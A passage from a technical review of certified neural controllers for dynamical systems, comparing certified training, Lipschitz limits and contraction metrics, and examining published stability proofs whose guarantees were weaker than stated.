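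Wei and colleagues therefore set each controller's cap at or slightly above the spectral norm of the LQR's gain matrix. These caps range from 3 for path following and the robot arm to 84 for cart-pole. In the main experiments, the cap on V is 5 for the third-order system and 1 for all the others. No experiment varied the controller's cap, so its effect on the length of the proof has not been measured.

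A controller with a smaller Lipschitz constant γ_π may also help when the physics is uncertain. Suppose the error in the designer's model is zero at the equilibrium and has Lipschitz constants K_x in the state and K_u in the command. The error at a state x is then at most (K_x + K_u γ_π)‖x‖. The method of Wei and colleagues can treat this error as a disturbance. V must decrease despite the disturbance, and a smaller γ_π lowers the bound on its size.

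### Robustness instead of speed

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) uses Lipschitz limits only for robustness. Its controller must reach a goal and avoid an unsafe set even if every next state x' is shifted by up to δ in each coordinate. V therefore has to fall by a margin ε at every state within δ of x'.

They train the controller too. It first learns by reinforcement learning, V then trains alone for several epochs, and from there the two networks train together on counterexamples from Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. The Lipschitz limits apply only to V. Three losses enforce the stronger condition:

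- Adversarial training uses PGD to find the shifted state where V is highest, and requires V to be lower there than at x by at least ε.
- The neighbourhood loss replaces that search with a guaranteed bound, max(0, V(x') + Lδ − V(x) + ε), where L is a Lipschitz constant of V.
- The global penalty keeps L below a cap and requires a decrease of ε only at x' itself. A decrease of at least ε − Lδ then remains after any permitted shift.

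Marabou searched for the largest shift that each trained controller and V could provably withstand. The table gives averages over five trials for a pendulum and a spacecraft docking task with four state dimensions. The caps were 3 for the pendulum and 1 for docking.

| Training | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness loss | 0.0042 ± 0.0012 | 0.0086 ± 0.0009 |
| Adversarial | 0.0081 ± 0.0004 | 0.0124 ± 0.0010 |
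| Neighbourhood loss | 0.0062 ± 0.0022 | 0.0154 ± 0.0016 |
| Global penalty | 0.0072 ± 0.0017 | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 4.6 times in the size of the tolerated shift, not in verification speed. This figure comes from an earlier pendulum result in which the bound rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084, an increase of 460 per cent, making the new bound 5.6 times the old one. In the five-trial averages, the best method on each task roughly doubled the bound. The gain was smaller mainly because the pendulum's baseline was much higher than in the earlier result.

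On the pendulum, where ε was 0.005 and the Lipschitz cap was 3, the Lipschitz formula alone guarantees robustness to shifts of at most 0.0017. Marabou proved robustness to shifts more than four times as large on average, because it checks how V behaves around each next state instead of assuming the steepest possible slope everywhere.

Robust training could plausibly shorten ordinary proofs too. If V falls at every state within δ of x', an error of up to δ in the verifier's estimate of x' cannot turn a true decrease into an apparent increase. Wang and colleagues give no verification times that would test this, but they report how many rounds of training and checking the docking task needed under different caps. A cap of 1 needed three rounds, and caps of 2 and 3 needed six each. Training did not converge within twelve hours with a cap of 0.8. These counts are only weak evidence of shorter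 proofs, because each round includes retraining and a difference of three rounds could easily be due to chance.

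## What happens when training minimises the verifier's own bounds?

Certified training lowers the verifier's bounds directly, whereas weight penalties and Lipschitz limits remove things that tend to loosen them. At each step, the training program runs bound propagation on many small boxes of states. For each box, it computes an upper limit on how badly any state inside could violate the Lyapunov condition, then adjusts the networks to lower that limit. The program can differentiate this limit like any other loss because bound propagation consists of simple arithmetic on the weights.

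Researchers developed the method around 2018 for image classifiers, where each box is a tiny neighbourhood of one image. But bounds over a controller's whole region of interest are too loose to train on, so the program must first split the region up.

### Loose bounds without a counterexample

In the toy controller with two cancelling neurons, the loss on counterexamples is the same for every k, but the interval bound is not. A cell from a to a + w passes if the upper bound on the next state is no higher than a, and the bound overshoots a by

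(1 + 0.1k)w − 0.1a

A cell adds to the certified loss if its overshoot is positive. The overshoot's slope with respect to k is 0.1w, where w is the cell's width, so gradient descent lowers k even though no state violates the Lyapunov condition. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.52, the overshoot is 0.05 at k = 40. Training lowers k until the overshoot reaches zero at k = 15.

If the designer halves the cell beforehand, both halves already pass at k = 40, so the loss is zero and the controller keeps its large cancelling weights. Smaller boxes therefore make certified training easier, but they also weaken the training signal that makes the networks easier to verify. The designer has to decide how much of the looseness in the bounds to remove by splitting and how much by changing the weights.

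### CT-BaB step by step

Shi and colleagues call their method CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch-and-bound. An early version of the paper, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), gives most of the settings.

The program first cuts the region of interest into a grid of boxes, which form the training set. It sizes the boxes to fill one or two batches of 30,000. Training for the planar quadrotor started with 46,336 boxes.

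For every box in a batch, the program computes an upper bound ḡ on g, which Yang and colleagues defined to measure how far a network violates the requirement of a decrease below the threshold ρ. The program uses linear bounds for the final result, but interval arithmetic for the ranges of the hidden layers, which it needs to place the lines around each ReLU. Interval arithmetic is looser but faster, and Shi and colleagues note that it may also make the loss easier to optimise.

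If V were small outside the region of interest, a trajectory that left the region would seem to satisfy the decrease condition. The program therefore treats V as slightly above ρ at any next state outside the region.

The loss is

mean of max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ · max(0, g_PGD + ε) + L_region

The mean runs over the boxes. g_PGD is the worst violation that a ten-step PGD search finds in them, and L_region is the penalty that applies when too few random states lie below the threshold. The weight λ is 0.0001, while the first term averages over 30,000 boxes and so gives each box a weight of about 0.00003. The worst counterexample in a batch therefore counts about three times as much as the bound on a single box.

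The PGD term removes real violations early, so the bounds are then minimised to make the condition provable. The term also helps with boxes whose bounds never fall to zero during training. If PGD finds no violation in such a box, a stronger verifier may still prove the condition there later.

In the printed formula, the margin ε = 0.01 has no effect on the decrease of V. Below the threshold, g contains a ReLU and cannot be negative, so training does not reward a larger decrease than the condition requires. The margin only pushes V slightly further above ρ at states outside the certified region. Any slack for the verifier therefore has to come from tighter bounds.

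After 100 training steps, the program begins to split boxes. It halves every box in the batch whose bound is still positive and replaces it in the training set with the two halves. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one that gives the lowest total loss over the two halves. A six-dimensional box requires bounds on 12 trial halves, which a graphics card can compute in parallel.

In the early version, the quadrotor's training set grew to 34 million boxes, about 740 times the initial number. Cutting every box equally often would have meant halving each initial box nine or ten times, fewer than two per dimension, but the cuts clustered where at least one state variable was close to its equilibrium value. For the pendulum with weak motors, they clustered along the line of zero angular speed rather than around the equilibrium itself. V tends to be small in such places, so there is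 less decrease to detect.

After training, α,β-CROWN has to prove the condition everywhere, splitting further where necessary, so training does not have to complete the proof. When training ended, linear bounds without further splitting proved 88 per cent of the quadrotor's boxes and all of the pendulum's. In the version published in 2026, α,β-CROWN can start from the final training boxes instead of the undivided region, which keeps the splits made during training.

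### Better networks or better boxes?

The main comparison is with Yang and colleagues, who train on counterexamples. Both groups use networks of the same form and size and verify with α,β-CROWN. The table shows their results for the two quadrotors. "Total" means training plus verification.

| | Quadrotor, full state (6 dimensions) | Quadrotor with lidar (8 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours | 8.9 hours |
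| Verification, Shi and colleagues, from the undivided region | 144 s | over 12 hours |
| Verification, Shi and colleagues, from the training boxes | 49 s | 0.8 hours |
| Total, Yang and colleagues | 1.24 hours | 9.02 hours |
| Total, Shi and colleagues | 1.51 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Certified volume relative to Yang and colleagues | about 16 times | 164 times |

On the six-dimensional quadrotor, most of the speedup comes from the trained networks. Starting from the undivided region, the verifier was about 27 times faster on them than on Yang and colleagues' networks. Loading the training boxes made it another three times faster.

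For the lidar quadrotor, by contrast, the verifier had not finished checking the new networks after 12 hours without the training boxes, while the older networks took 8.9 hours. The new networks may still be easier to verify relative to the size of their region, because the decrease condition has to hold over 164 times the volume. But the speedup of more than 11 times in Shi and colleagues' abstract depends on loading the training boxes.

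The gain was a factor of three on one quadrotor and at least 15 on the other, which is too large to come only from loading boxes so that the verifier doesn't repeat earlier cuts. A search that halves boxes until it has N of them must process 2N − 1 boxes in total. If the verifier would have made the same cuts, starting from the final N boxes would save at most half the work.

The training boxes must therefore suit the proof better than the ones the verifier produces. Training may choose better cuts because it compares the loss for every dimension before cutting. Or it may have adjusted the weights until the bounds were tight on these particular boxes, and other boxes of the same size might have looser bounds. Retraining the networks on one set of boxes and starting verification from another could distinguish between these explanations.

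Certified training shortens verification but lengthens training. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, training took about an hour and a half, compared with roughly ten minutes for Yang and colleagues, and training and verification together took 22 per cent longer. For the lidar quadrotor, training took about two hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total time was still less than a third as long. Certified training compares better if a designer has to verify the same networks more than once, for instance at several thresholds. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, a second run of the verifier would be enough to make CT-BaB faster overall.

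Verification time improves little on two-dimensional systems. In the early version, verification took 26 to 32 seconds for the four pendulum and path-tracking tasks, compared with 25 to 39 seconds for the networks of Yang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute the small difference to α,β-CROWN's startup time and to easy problems leaving the graphics card mostly idle. The certified regions were still 1.1 to 2.1 times as large as those for Yang and colleagues' networks.

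Volume ratios also look more dramatic in high dimensions. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is on average 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and the factor of 16 in six dimensions corresponds to 1.6 times the width.

### Do the two groups solve the same problems?

The lidar quadrotor has the largest ratio, and its boxes are also the best matched, since both groups give identical regions of interest. The larger certified region is therefore not the result of a larger box. A certified region cannot be larger than the box that contains it, so a 164-fold increase means that Yang and colleagues had certified at most 0.6 per cent of the box.

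The sensor may differ, though. Yang and colleagues describe six lidar rays, while Shi and colleagues list four, spread over almost the same angle. Fewer rays give the controller less information but leave the verifier fewer operations to bound. Shi and colleagues say they follow the earlier system, and where its paper and source code disagreed, they took some details of the networks from the code, so the four rays may come from the code too.

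For the six-dimensional quadrotor, Yang and colleagues allow tilts of up to 90 degrees and Shi and colleagues list 180, which doubles the volume of the box. The early version states that all its settings follow Yang and colleagues, so the larger limit could be a misprint. If the limit is correct, the new networks passed verification in less time on a larger box, and the comparison understates the speedup. The larger box could explain at most a small part of the growth in the certified region, because the region fills only about 1 per cent of the box.

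The mismatch matters more for the pendulum with output feedback. Yang and colleagues used an angle limit of 0.4π in their main experiment, where the motor can exert only a third of gravity's maximum torque. Shi and colleagues list 0.7π. Yang and colleagues also used 0.7π, but in a second experiment with a motor about four times as strong and a box with 9.4 times the volume. Differences in time or volume between the 0.4π and 0.7π versions would therefore be weak evidence about the training method.

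In the early version, Shi and colleagues trained with a threshold of 1 but verified at 0.9, which makes the proof easier. The quadrotor's V is quadratic, so if its sublevel set lies inside the box, the lower threshold reduces the set's volume by 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues made a similar reduction. The early version also reported a quadrotor verification time of 11.5 minutes, nearly five times the 144 seconds in the published version. Changes to the training settings or the verifier can evidently matter almost as much as some of the differences between methods.

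### What the ablations cover

In the early version, Shi and colleagues tested how much the splitting rule contributes on the six-dimensional quadrotor with two variants. One started with many small boxes and never split them. The other split unproved boxes along their longest side instead of comparing the losses.

| | CT-BaB | No splitting during training | Splitting the longest side |
|---|---|---|---|
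| Boxes at the end | 34 million | 65 million | 20 million |
| Proved by linear bounds | 88% | 99.95% | 90% |
| Same, without boxes proved to lie outside the sublevel set | 87% | 38% | 56% |
| Passed α,β-CROWN | yes | no | no |
| Volume of the sublevel set | 54 | 0.08 | 0.0095 |

The variant without splitting has the highest share of proved boxes but is nearly useless. Almost all its boxes pass because V is above the threshold, which doesn't require good control. Among the boxes that might contain states below the threshold, only 38 per cent pass. When bounds are too loose to prove a decrease, the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the region where V must decrease. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this with a heavier penalty on small regions, but training failed to converge and left many counterexamples.

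The experiment shows that the choice of cuts is essential to CT-BaB. It doesn't show how much the certified bounds contribute compared with counterexamples, because both variants also train on bounds. Measuring that would require removing the first term of the loss and keeping everything else the same. The comparison with Yang and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect either, because the methods differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues start from random weights instead of an LQR, enlarge the region using a target share instead of candidate states, and have no L1 penalty in their printed loss.

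The L1 penalty should be tested separately. It could complement certified training by removing weights that cancel each other out in parts of the region where every box already passes and the bounds no longer affect training. Shi and colleagues also did not report what happens when the verifier uses a carefully chosen set of boxes on the networks of Yang and colleagues. If those networks also became much faster to verify, part of the advantage would come from the splitting rule and would be available without certified training.

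Experience with image classifiers suggests caution about comparisons between whole methods. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) observe that researchers often evaluated certified-training methods with different training schedules and verifiers, and with poorly tuned settings, so they built a common benchmark to correct for this. Neural control has no such benchmark yet, and Shi and colleagues tuned the target share separately for each system.

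### Training a contraction metric through bounds

The same approach works for certificates other than Lyapunov functions. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller together with a contraction metric, which proves that trajectories approach each other. This suits a drone that must follow a moving reference. The distance to the reference, measured by the metric, takes the place of the Lyapunov function V.

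The metric gives every state x a positive-definite matrix M(x), and a small displacement δ from x has the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop's velocity with respect to the state, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along the motion. All such lengths shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct) if the matrix

MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric (2020)* describes an earlier method that trains both networks on sampled states. Minimising the violation of the contraction condition alone gave poor results, so the method adds two further loss terms to guide the metric. Harapanahalli and colleagues replace the samples with linear bounds over whole boxes. A loss of zero is then already a proof, with no separate verification afterwards.

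Harapanahalli and colleagues needed two pieces of algebra to make the bounds tight enough. The first changes how the condition is written. The metric network outputs a matrix Θ, and M is ΘᵀΘ plus a small multiple of the identity. Θ appears many times in the formula above, and bound propagation doesn't fully account for every occurrence having the same value. They therefore write the matrix in the condition as G + Gᵀ and bound G, which combines several terms before multiplying them by Θᵀ.

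In their one-dimensional example, Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives an upper bound of 1.5, so the proof fails. The rearranged formula has the same value at every state, but interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 0, so the proof succeeds. A designer can therefore sometimes shorten a proof by rewriting the condition, without retraining.

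The second piece of algebra deals with the eigenvalues. Bound propagation gives a lowest and a highest value for each of the n² entries of G, and the condition must hold for every matrix within those limits. These extreme values can be combined into 2 to the power n² matrices, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. A theorem from 1994 reduces the number of matrices to check to 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for n = 10, which a graphics card can check in parallel.

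Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor with ten state dimensions, using two hidden layers of 32 neurons for each network. They started with a box a hundredth of the final size in each direction, and enlarged it by another hundredth whenever the loss reached zero. At each size, they divided the box into only 100 parts by cutting along the two tilt angles. Training took 644 seconds on an ordinary desktop graphics card. The final box allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre, speeds up to 5 metres per second and tilts up to 22.5 degrees.

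The task partly explains why 100 parts are enough in ten dimensions, when CT-BaB used 34 million in six. In this model, the drone's acceleration depends only on its thrust and two tilt angles, so most of the ten dimensions add no nonlinearity to the physics. The contraction condition also avoids the small boxes that Lyapunov proofs need near the equilibrium, because it compares rates of shrinking for displacements of any size, and so its margin doesn't have to vanish at any state.

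Harapanahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is more limited than a certified region of attraction. They do not limit the commands or prove that trajectories stay in the box, and the guarantee holds only for a reference with enough room around it. In their simulations, some trajectories left the box and came back.

Applied in the simplest way, the guarantee covers only small starting errors. Training kept the eigenvalues of M between 1 and 50, so the theorem covers a starting error of size r if a ball of radius √50·r, about 7 times r, fits in the box around the reference. For a hovering drone, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians caps the ball's radius, so r can be at most about 0.055, or 5.5 centimetres if the whole error is in position. Using the exact metric could cover larger errors, but it requires shortest paths under the metric, which are hard to compute.

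The study shows that training can drive certified bounds to zero in ten dimensions. It also does not compare this approach with training the same networks on samples and verifying them afterwards, so it does not measure how much time the approach saves.

### Memory, dimension and failed training

CT-BaB's training set takes little memory at its present size. A six-dimensional box consists of 12 numbers, so 34 million boxes need about 1.6 gigabytes in single precision. The verifier processed 2.7 billion boxes in the complete proof for the lidar quadrotor, and storing them all would take around 170 gigabytes. A verifier can discard each box once it has proved it, but training has to keep its boxes because the next change to the weights may break a bound that held before, so it makes sense to leave the last and finest cuts to the verifier.

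The number of boxes rises quickly with dimension, as it does in a proof by sampling. Trying every dimension before each cut also takes more computation, though only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues expect splitting the state space to become less efficient in higher dimensions, and suggest splitting on the ranges of individual neurons instead, as verifiers for image classifiers do. The amount of computation would then depend more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the number of state variables.

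The number of matrix checks in the contraction method also grows exponentially with dimension. Each part of the box needs 1,024 checks in ten dimensions, about a million in twenty and about a billion in thirty. For systems with more dimensions than that, verification has so far required a simpler property. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan train controllers for systems with more than 50 state dimensions and prove that trajectories never leave a polytope. They do this by checking the signs of a larger auxiliary system's velocity at a single point, so there is no region to split. But staying inside a polytope doesn't imply that the state converges to a target.

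Certified training can also fail even when dimension is not a problem. If the bounds are loose, it may shrink the certified region almost to nothing, as the two variants of CT-BaB did. If training pushes harder for a large region, it may never remove the counterexamples. Even the full method does not succeed from every random start. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that its success rate over repeated runs ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the system. The training times above are for successful runs, so any restarts would add to them.

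## Which published guarantees were weaker than they appeared?

A verification time means little unless the verifier checked the right condition over the right set of states. Some well-known results don't meet this standard, either because the checked condition implies something weaker than convergence to the equilibrium or because an error in the code left part of the region unchecked.

### What Chang and colleagues proved

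The abstract of *Neural Lyapunov Control* describes the system as "provably stable" once the solver finds no counterexample. The formula that Chang and colleagues give to dReal supports a weaker statement. It asks for a state that satisfies

Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0)

If no such state exists, V is positive and falling everywhere in the domain except in a ball of radius √ε. The table shows the final checks, with a dash where the main text gives no value.

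| System | State dimensions | Radius of the domain | ε | Radius of the excluded ball | Relaxed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.2 | no |
| Path following | 2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | no |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | yes |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | – | 0.01 | 0.1 | yes |

Chang and colleagues call deviations inside the excluded ball physically insignificant, but the pendulum can tilt 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, inside it. The ball may have been smaller in practice, because in their pseudocode the radius is ε itself. The ε they used during training, 0.25, also makes more sense as a radius, because under the formula it excludes a ball of radius 0.5, which is the two-link robot's whole domain.

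The formula also omits the requirement V(0) = 0. The training loss penalises V(0)², but a small penalty does not prove that V(0) is zero. Subtracting V(0) from V would fix this without changing the slope, but the solver would then have to check again that V is positive. The omission matters less than the ball does, because V is still positive outside the ball and falls there at some minimum rate, so a trajectory that starts outside must reach the ball.

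The relaxed conditions are a more serious weakness. For the ducted fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Only the two-dimensional systems therefore have a proof of the stated conditions. Chang and colleagues don't give the size or form of the change. They refer readers to a project website for its effect, but the site's main page doesn't mention it. If the relaxed condition allowed V to rise slowly, a trajectory could stall or drift outwards at states that passed the check.

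As Chang and colleagues note, the domain is not a region of attraction; only a sublevel set that fits inside it qualifies. For the pendulum, the domain is a disc with a radius of 6 and an area of 113, much larger than the guaranteed region. When Wu and colleagues ran the method ten times without a torque limit, the certified region had an average area of 11 and a maximum of 22.

The same confusion may explain an oddity in the paper's comparison with an older method, which searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions by sum-of-squares optimisation. Chang and colleagues report that the polynomial function for the pendulum passed dReal's complete check, but that many simulated trajectories leave its region. Trajectories cannot leave a sublevel set that lies inside a correctly checked domain, so the plotted region may have extended beyond that domain, or the check or the simulation may have contained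 an error.

### Reported errors and failed reruns

Yang and colleagues write that the method of Chang and colleagues "suffered beyond 2 dimensions" and link to a report of errors and reproducibility problems. They do not describe the errors, so readers cannot judge from the paper how serious they are. Chang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or correction, and their September 2022 revision keeps both the formula and the sentence about relaxed conditions.

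As early as peer review, one reviewer of the paper by Chang and colleagues found the experiments hard to reproduce from the information provided. The reviewer also asked how often training fails, and whether it fails more often on larger systems.

In reruns by Wu and colleagues, the success rate on the pendulum was 20 per cent with limited torque and 100 per cent without the limit. On path tracking, it was 100 per cent for a domain of radius 1 and 80 per cent for a radius of 1.5. No run succeeded on cart-pole or PVTOL, mainly because dReal became extremely slow as training went on. It completed 167 checks in two hours in one cart-pole run, and 394 checks in 24 hours in one PVTOL run.

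These reruns suggest that the method rarely produces a proof in four or more dimensions. They do not refute the original results for the robot and the ducted fan, because they used other machines and imposed limits on the motors.

### Arrival without convergence

A check that excludes a ball around the target can succeed even if the closed loop never settles there. One example is the one-dimensional system dx/dt = 0.01x − x³ with V(x) = x². Along the motion, V changes at the rate 2x²(0.01 − x²), which is negative wherever |x| is above 0.1. With ε = 0.04, the check covers only states where |x| is at least 0.2, so it succeeds. But states near 0 move away from it and settle at 0.1 or −0.1, like a pendulum that comes to rest leaning slightly.

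The state does not have to stay in the ball either. After it leaves, V can be as high as its maximum in the ball, so the proof guarantees only that the state stays in the sublevel set with that threshold. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.2, the threshold is 4 and the set extends to x₁ = 2, ten times the radius of the ball. Long, thin sublevel sets therefore weaken the guarantee near the target. Excluding a small sublevel set instead of a ball avoids this problem, because a trajectory that enters the set cannot leave it.

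In discrete time, the state can also jump out of the excluded region. Wu and colleagues exclude a box of half-width ε = 0.1. If their pendulum is at an angle of 0.1 radians with an angular velocity of 0.1 radians per second, the LQR from which training starts brings the angular velocity to −0.21 radians per second in one step. The state is then outside the box, although this controller stabilises the pendulum.

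The theorem of Wu and colleagues allows for such jumps, but its promise that the state stays near the equilibrium holds only if a box of half-width c₂ε fits inside the region of interest and c₂ε is below the threshold ρ. If the controller gives the correct resting command,

c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π)

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the machine and the controller, measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

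For the cart-pole, the LQR controller that training starts from does not meet this requirement. Its gains add up to 48.5 and L_f is at least 1.59, so c₂ε is at least 7.7, while the region of interest extends only to 1. Any linear controller that balances the pole needs a gain above 10.8 on the angle, which still makes c₂ε at least 1.7. With these controllers, a proof at ε = 0.1 shows that the state reaches the excluded box, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about what happens afterwards.

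The actual behaviour is probably much better than the Lipschitz constants imply, because they are worst-case bounds at every stage. Under the LQR, one step from the excluded box takes no coordinate beyond about 0.34. A direct analysis near the equilibrium could therefore succeed where the general theorem does not apply.

The excluded box is also more significant than it looks, because it takes up a much larger share of the certified region than of the region of interest. For cart-pole, Wu and colleagues report that the box makes up 0.01 per cent of the region of interest. But the box has a volume of 0.0016 and the certified region has an average volume of only 0.021, so the box makes up about 8 per cent of the certified region.

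Ledesma Martin and Pauli follow Wu and colleagues in excluding a neighbourhood of the equilibrium from verification. They acknowledge that this can give practical stability but does not establish convergence to the equilibrium. Their proposition about certified regions nevertheless assumes that the Lyapunov function V decreases at every state except the equilibrium itself, and their solver does not check this inside the excluded neighbourhood.

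### Closing the gap near the equilibrium

A separate proof for the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, like that of Hu and colleagues, can restore full convergence. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2024) why dReal cannot provide this proof directly. The solver allows a small numerical error, and the slope of V is exactly zero at the equilibrium, so dReal always finds nearby states that seem to violate the condition, whatever precision the user chooses.

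Their remedy for quadratic functions has three steps:

1. Compute an LQR and its quadratic Lyapunov function V_P.
2. Prove that V_P falls under the linear controller wherever V_P ≤ c₁, for the largest c₁ that works. For small deviations, the decrease is proportional to the square of the deviation, and the error of the linear approximation shrinks faster than that.
3. Use dReal only on the ring where V_P lies between c₁ and a larger threshold c. The equilibrium is not in the ring, so the solver can succeed.

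The pendulum shows how much the second step can achieve. With the parameters and LQR of Wu and colleagues, but in continuous time, the angle θ and the angular speed ω satisfy

dω/dt = 19.6 sin θ − 52.7θ − 28.7ω

Replacing sin θ by θ gives a linear system. For that system, the function

V_P = 1.028θ² + 0.030θω + 0.018ω²

falls at a rate of exactly r², where r² = θ² + ω². The replacement changes the sine by at most |θ|³/6. Carrying that error through the calculation shows that the slope of V_P in the true system is at most −r² + 0.154r⁴, which is negative up to r = 2.5.

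A ball of radius 0.2 lies inside the set V_P ≤ 0.042, which extends no further than r = 1.6. Every trajectory that enters the ball therefore converges to the equilibrium. A neural V is needed only to prove that trajectories reach the ball, because a few lines of algebra prove convergence from there.

The calculation has to use the trained controller, not the LQR that training started from. This is easy for Chang and colleagues' controllers. *Appendices to the Neural Lyapunov Control paper* lists the controllers for the two-link robot, in which each command is a weighted sum of the four state variables with no constant term.

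If no unit in a ReLU controller switches exactly at the equilibrium, the controller is linear in a small neighbourhood and the same method applies there. A network without bias terms needs more work, because all its first-layer units switch at the equilibrium and the closed loop behaves like a different linear system in each direction. The designer must then find one quadratic function that decreases for all of these systems, or use a more flexible function.

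### The unchecked half of the PVTOL box

Wu and colleagues described their method as the first automated approach to return a provably stable controller for cart-pole and PVTOL. Yang and colleagues inspected the code and found that it did not support the claim for PVTOL.

The check was meant to cover every state in the box from −1 to 1 except a small cube around the equilibrium. A state lies outside that cube if at least one of its six coordinates has a magnitude of 0.1 or more. The code tested the smallest magnitude instead of the largest, so it checked only states where all six coordinates met that threshold.

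The cube that was meant to be left out of the check is a millionth of the box's volume. The mistake left out 1 − 0.9⁶ of the volume, or about 47 per cent. The unchecked region consists of six slabs, one for each coordinate, which meet at the equilibrium and extend to the faces of the box. It includes every state in the box where the aircraft is almost level, whatever its speed and position.

The unchecked share is probably far higher within the certified region, which had an average volume of only 0.011. A cube of that volume has a half-width of 0.24, and all six coordinates have a magnitude of at least 0.1 in only 4 per cent of it. The percentage is even lower for a longer, thinner box of the same volume aligned with the axes. The program had therefore checked very little of the region it reported as certified.

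This gap is worse than an excluded ball, because it invalidates even the proof that trajectories get close to the equilibrium. V may rise whenever the state is in a slab, and a trajectory can enter a slab far from the equilibrium, so the proof doesn't rule out the trajectory leaving the sublevel set.

Yang and colleagues found the mistake in code released by 10 December 2023, and could reproduce the published results with that version. A version released on 29 December corrected the mistake, but the corrected program failed to finish training on PVTOL. The original controllers may still stabilise the aircraft, since the unchecked states may satisfy the condition. The failed training suggests, however, that the condition is much harder to satisfy over the full box.

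Wu and colleagues prove that any networks their algorithm returns satisfy the conditions. The proof covers the algorithm as written, but the program had a mistake in one constraint, so the proof did not apply to it. A PGD search over the whole box, coded separately from the solver's constraints, might have exposed any violations in the slabs. The mistake does not affect the cart-pole result, although that result's guarantee near the equilibrium has the limits described above.

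### Do certified sets stay invariant in discrete time?

A set is invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. Yang et al. argue that the certified sets in earlier work need not be invariant. They say that Chang et al., Dai et al., and Wu et al. all set the threshold ρ to the smallest value of V on the faces of the box.

In discrete time, that threshold would be unsafe, because a state can jump over a face without landing on it. For example, let the box run from −1 to 1 with V(x) = |x| inside it, and suppose V is 0.3 at x = ±1.5, outside the box. The threshold from the faces is 1. If the closed loop takes the state from 0.8 to 1.5, V falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the decrease condition holds, but the state has left the box and the proof does not cover its later steps.

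Wu and colleagues avoid this problem, which their appendix describes with a similar example, by setting the threshold below the minimum of V over the whole outer region that the closed loop can reach from the box in one step. In the example above, that region extends to 1.5 and the smallest value of V there is 0.3, so the threshold must be below 0.3, which excludes the state 0.8 from the certified set.

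Ledesma Martin and Pauli prove that a threshold chosen this way makes the certified set invariant, but their proposition contains a small error. They define the certified set as all states with V below the threshold and assume that these states lie in the box. If V is an ordinary network, it could also fall below the threshold somewhere beyond the outer region. Their algorithm for extending the region avoids this problem by keeping only states inside the verified box, as Wu and colleagues do.

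The criticism also does not apply to Chang and colleagues, because they work in continuous time, where a trajectory cannot jump over the boundary. It could apply to Dai and colleagues, who work in discrete time, if they minimised V only over the faces of the box. Even then, this would make no difference for a V that rises along every ray from the equilibrium, such as a quadratic one, because its minimum over the outer region lies on those faces.

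A drawback of the outer region is that the threshold must be below V throughout it, although Wu and colleagues take all their training samples from the box. For their pendulum, the box extends to 12, and their formula puts the edge of the outer region at 22.6, because full torque can change the angular speed by a large amount in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli draw training states from a larger region, which can help keep V high outside the box. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by checking directly that each successor lies in the box. Their other criticism, that the older certified sets are smaller than necessary, is still valid.

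### The model and the machine

Every proof so far applies to a mathematical model of the machine. Wu and colleagues, like Ledesma Martin and Pauli, convert continuous-time equations into steps of 0.05 seconds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the Euler method, which assumes that the velocity stays constant during each step. The proof then holds for the stepped model, but the real machine moves slightly differently.

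Continuous-time proofs assume that the controller reacts instantly, but Wu and colleagues point out that neural controllers need time to compute each command, so control is in effect discrete.

Both kinds of proof can succeed for a machine that diverges. The earlier example x' = 1.1x + 0.1u is the Euler model of dx/dt = x + u with a step of 0.1 seconds. Take the controller u = −20.5x, without a limit on the command:

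- In continuous time, the closed loop is dx/dt = −19.5x, which converges to 0.
- In the Euler model, it is x' = −0.95x, which also converges.
- If the controller holds each command for 0.1 seconds, as a digital controller would, the exact result is x' = −1.051x. The state grows by 5 per cent per step.

In all three cases V(x) = x² is the natural Lyapunov candidate, and only the third calculation reveals the failure, which the high gain causes. With the lower gain u = −2x, the Euler model gives 0.9x and the exact result is 0.895x. This error of 0.005|x| is much smaller than the 10 per cent decrease in |x| that the model predicts.

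A general repair is to prove a larger decrease than convergence requires. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V and falls by m at the predicted next state, it also falls at the true next state when the prediction error is less than m/L_V. Discretisation error usually shrinks towards zero at the equilibrium, so a margin that shrinks in proportion can cover it everywhere.

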